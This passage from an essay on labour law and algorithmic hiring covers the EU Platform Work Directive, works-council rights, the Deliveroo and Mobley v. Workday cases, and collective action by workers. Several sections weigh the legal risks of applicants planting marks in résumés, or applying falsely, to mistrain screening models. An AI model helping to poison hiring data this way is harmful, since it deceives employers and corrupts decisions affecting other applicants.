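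That paragraph requires the company to inform the works council of the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on access to and retention of employment, including profiling. The phrase "access to employment" covers screening software. Applicants have no right of their own under the paragraph, so they depend on representatives they didn't elect and who may be bound by confidentiality.

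The wording is unclear about how much the company has to reveal. For a system like pymetrics, the parameters would presumably include the 64 gameplay features and the 0.5 pass mark. It is less clear whether they would include the list of employees used as positive examples, which matters more. The representatives also can't use this right to stop the company from deploying the model, so they would have to persuade the company or threaten some other action.

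Just Eat, another delivery company, went further in an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021. It promised to tell workers' representatives which data its algorithms used to organise work, such as a rider's type of contract, hours and earlier deliveries. The agreement barred the use of data that could lead to discrimination, including sex and nationality. It also required human supervision and set up a joint committee on algorithms. Because Just Eat employed its riders, these terms became part of their ordinary employment conditions.

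The agreement mainly concerns how the company organises the work of riders it has already hired. A ban on using nationality also has limits, because a rider's languages or previous employers can give a model much the same information. A committee would have to compare results for different groups to detect this. Neither side appears to have published an example of the committee changing an algorithm.

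### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the only one of these European measures that gives applicants rights of their own. It covers automated systems that take or support decisions on recruitment, work assignments, pay and account suspensions. Before recruitment begins, a platform must tell applicants which of these systems it will use, their main parameters, and how much each parameter counts. It must also explain how a person's data or behaviour affects the result.

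Employed and self-employed people have different rights under the directive, which matters for freelancers.

| Right | Applicants | Employed platform workers | Self-employed platform workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the main parameters | Yes, for recruitment systems | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an individual decision | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some traders |
| Consultation of representatives before major changes | No | Yes | No |
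| Paid expert for representatives on platforms with over 250 workers in the country | No | Yes | No |

Consultation requires the platform to hear the representatives' opinion, but it can then go ahead anyway. The directive is stricter about harmful results. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effect of automated decisions and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination at work or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which may include modifying the system or switching it off.

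Some provisions could help workers organise. Platforms must offer workers a private channel to talk to each other and may not monitor it. They may not use automated systems to predict from personal data whether someone will join a union or take collective action. Workers can also take their ratings and reviews with them, or have the platform send the data straight to a third party, so a union could pool workers' data without the slow data requests that British Uber drivers relied on.

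The directive applies only to companies that organise work through a platform. A bank that screens applicants for permanent jobs isn't covered, even if its software works the same way.

Most applicants can't use these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). Another ten or so had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with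 sweeping new directive*, 2026).

A directive doesn't by itself bind private companies, so a courier in Berlin can't yet use it to demand a platform's parameters, although existing data-protection law gives her some rights. Unions warn that some governments plan to use its implementation to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive forbids countries to use it as a reason for lowering the general level of protection.

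### Whether any system changed

Documented changes to algorithms are rare, and the best-known European case came through a court. Deliveroo's Italian riders used to book shifts through an app that let those with the best records choose first. A rider who booked a shift and missed it lost points for reliability, whatever the reason. Riders who went on strike therefore fell in the ranking and had fewer good shifts to choose from. Unions sued, and in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalised people who had missed work because of illness or a strike.

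Deliveroo had already stopped using that booking system by the time of the ruling, so the ruling did not cause its removal, though the lawsuit may have contributed. The case also shows how an algorithm can penalise joint action without anyone intending it, just by treating every absence alike.

Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size gives a company a strong reason to add human review, but it doesn't show that Uber has done so. There seems to be no published case of a works council or union changing a trained model that screens job applicants. Such changes may happen in private negotiations, since an employer that drops a criterion before launch has no reason to announce it.

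### Joint action by employees and applicants in US law

Section 7 of the US National Labor Relations Act might protect workers from punishment for altering their data together. It protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, so private-sector employees can act together over their working conditions even without a union. The act's definition of an employee is not limited to one employer's staff. In *Phelps Dodge v. NLRB* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a company could not refuse to hire people because of their union membership, so the act also covers some job applicants.

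It is untested whether the National Labor Relations Act would protect applicants who plant a mark in their résumés. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) supports protection, because the Supreme Court held that mutual aid can include efforts to improve workers' position outside their own workplace. But the NLRB decided in *Toering Electric* (2007) that only an applicant genuinely interested in the job can claim that an employer unlawfully refused to hire her. That would probably exclude people who apply only to alter the training data, as well as the matched pairs of applications that a group might send to test whether its mark worked.

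Employees can also lose protection for acts that courts consider dishonest or disloyal, and for partial strikes, in which they stay at work but refuse some of their duties. An employee who deliberately played an assessment game badly would take a greater legal risk than one who openly complained about it. The act does not cover independent contractors, who include most of the freelancers and gig drivers in the disputes over ratings and pay.

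### When competition law treats workers as businesses

Independent contractors face a second problem, because competition law may treat them as separate businesses. US law forbids competitors to fix prices. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients refused new court-appointed cases until the city paid more. Within weeks, the city raised their pay to $35 an hour. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that their boycott was illegal price-fixing, however worthy its purpose.

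An agreement among DoorDash drivers to refuse orders below $7 resembles price-fixing. The drivers could argue that antitrust law's exemption for labour disputes protects them. In 2022, a US federal appeals court applied the exemption to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a dispute over pay. The jockeys were independent contractors, but the court found that they qualified because they were selling their labour. Drivers also supply cars, and it remains unsettled whether other courts would treat them like the jockeys.

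In September 2022, the European Commission published guidelines that place collective agreements on working conditions by self-employed people without employees outside the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, if these workers are in a position comparable to employees. This includes people who work through digital labour platforms, do the same work side by side with employees, or earn at least half their annual work income from one client. The Commission also said it would not intervene against agreements by other solo workers facing a much stronger client, such as one with ten or more staff or a turnover above €2 million.

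The guidelines mainly cover negotiation. If freelancers jointly refuse to work, the Commission will assess case by case whether the refusal was necessary and proportionate for reaching an agreement. A union that called a refusal after a platform had rejected talks would therefore be in a stronger position than an online group that simply set a minimum price. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

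Inserting a dash in résumés doesn't fix prices or withhold work, so it looks less like a cartel than #DeclineNow did. A group that used marks to steer clients towards its own members and away from rivals might still attract a complaint. No known case in the US or the EU has decided the question.

### Platform terms and false statements

A platform can close a freelancer's account much faster than a court can decide her rights. Platform terms commonly require accurate profiles and forbid attempts to manipulate the service. A planted mark might breach the ban on manipulation even if every word of the profile is true.

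Breaking a site's terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake job adverts and fake job seekers to test hiring sites for discrimination. A US district court held that merely breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse. The act also forbids intentionally damaging the integrity of data without authorisation. Courts have not tested whether that could cover records meant to mistrain a model.

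False statements carry clearer risks. German law lets an employer cancel an employment contract that it entered because of deliberate deception. Most US employers can dismiss someone for lying on her application. The US Supreme Court held in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) that misconduct discovered after a dismissal can limit what a worker recovers in a discrimination claim, so an applicant who invents a skill to get past a biased model may lose part of her remedy for the bias.

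The text-only strategy carries less of this risk, because adding a dash states nothing false about the applicant. A false label would be hard to defend as an honest mistake if an employer found that a thousand people had entered the same one in the same week.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Applicants who have no union can sue, and the US case over hiring algorithms that has advanced furthest is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied without success for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. His main argument is disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it shuts out a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally.

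On 16 May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) allowed the age claim to proceed as a "collective action", which here means a group lawsuit that people must opt into, rather than an effort to alter data. The judge found that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this first stage as a low bar. The US agency that enforces job discrimination laws had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed.

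*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against Workday. But Law360 reports another ruling that year that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. A vendor can thus test its software for bias without showing applicants the results.

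More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which Workday said could include millions of applicants. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

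Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It says each employer decides which features to switch on. It also says the applicants' statements describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence, because most applications fail at any employer. Only a comparison of rejection rates could show what the software did.

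The applicants' difficulty is partly a lack of disclosure. Nobody had to tell them whether an algorithm scored them, so they can't easily prove that one did. Workday adds that their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had produced contained no ages. A rule like the Platform Work Directive's, which tells applicants about the system before recruitment starts, would make the first problem much smaller.

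Unlike a planted mark, a win for the applicants in court could lead to an order to change a product that Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use. But four years after Mobley first sued, the parties will still be arguing about who belongs to the group, and a hiring model may go through several versions in that time.

### Leverage or a fragile substitute

Some people see data campaigns as a way to get employers to negotiate. Employers seldom give up control over hiring voluntarily, as the longshoremen's strike shows, and applicants have no work to withhold. Their data may be the only thing they have that an employer needs. Pooled records, for example, have already helped Uber drivers take a pay dispute to court.

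The case is weaker for planted marks. To use a mark as a threat, a group has to tell the employer that it exists, and the employer can then delete it. Unlike a strike, which depends on publicity, a mark works best when nobody knows about it. The group could threaten to plant a new mark each month, but the employer could respond by giving written applications less weight.

Secret campaigns could also make later bargaining harder. If a union had encouraged people to claim false skills, an employer would have good reason to doubt any certificates the union offered in return for better rules. Workers also risk retaliation, since platforms have threatened to close accounts after other campaigns. Simet and Bacciarelli describe drivers in a dozen countries accepting unsafe rides because they feared refusing would harm their ratings.

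An open refusal to supply data avoids most of these problems. To train a model, pymetrics needed 50 people to play its games, so 31 refusals in a team of 80 would have been enough to prevent it. Fewer would have been enough if the client considered only some of the team good performers. The employees wouldn't have to deceive anyone, and they could end the refusal as soon as the employer agreed to their terms, which might include fairer treatment of applicants.

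There is no record of employees refusing to provide the examples a hiring system learns from. In the US, refusing one assigned task while continuing with the rest might count as an unprotected partial strike. The vendor could look for examples at another office or use fewer. An employer that screens résumés with a general language model needs no examples from its own staff, so its employees would have no data to withhold.
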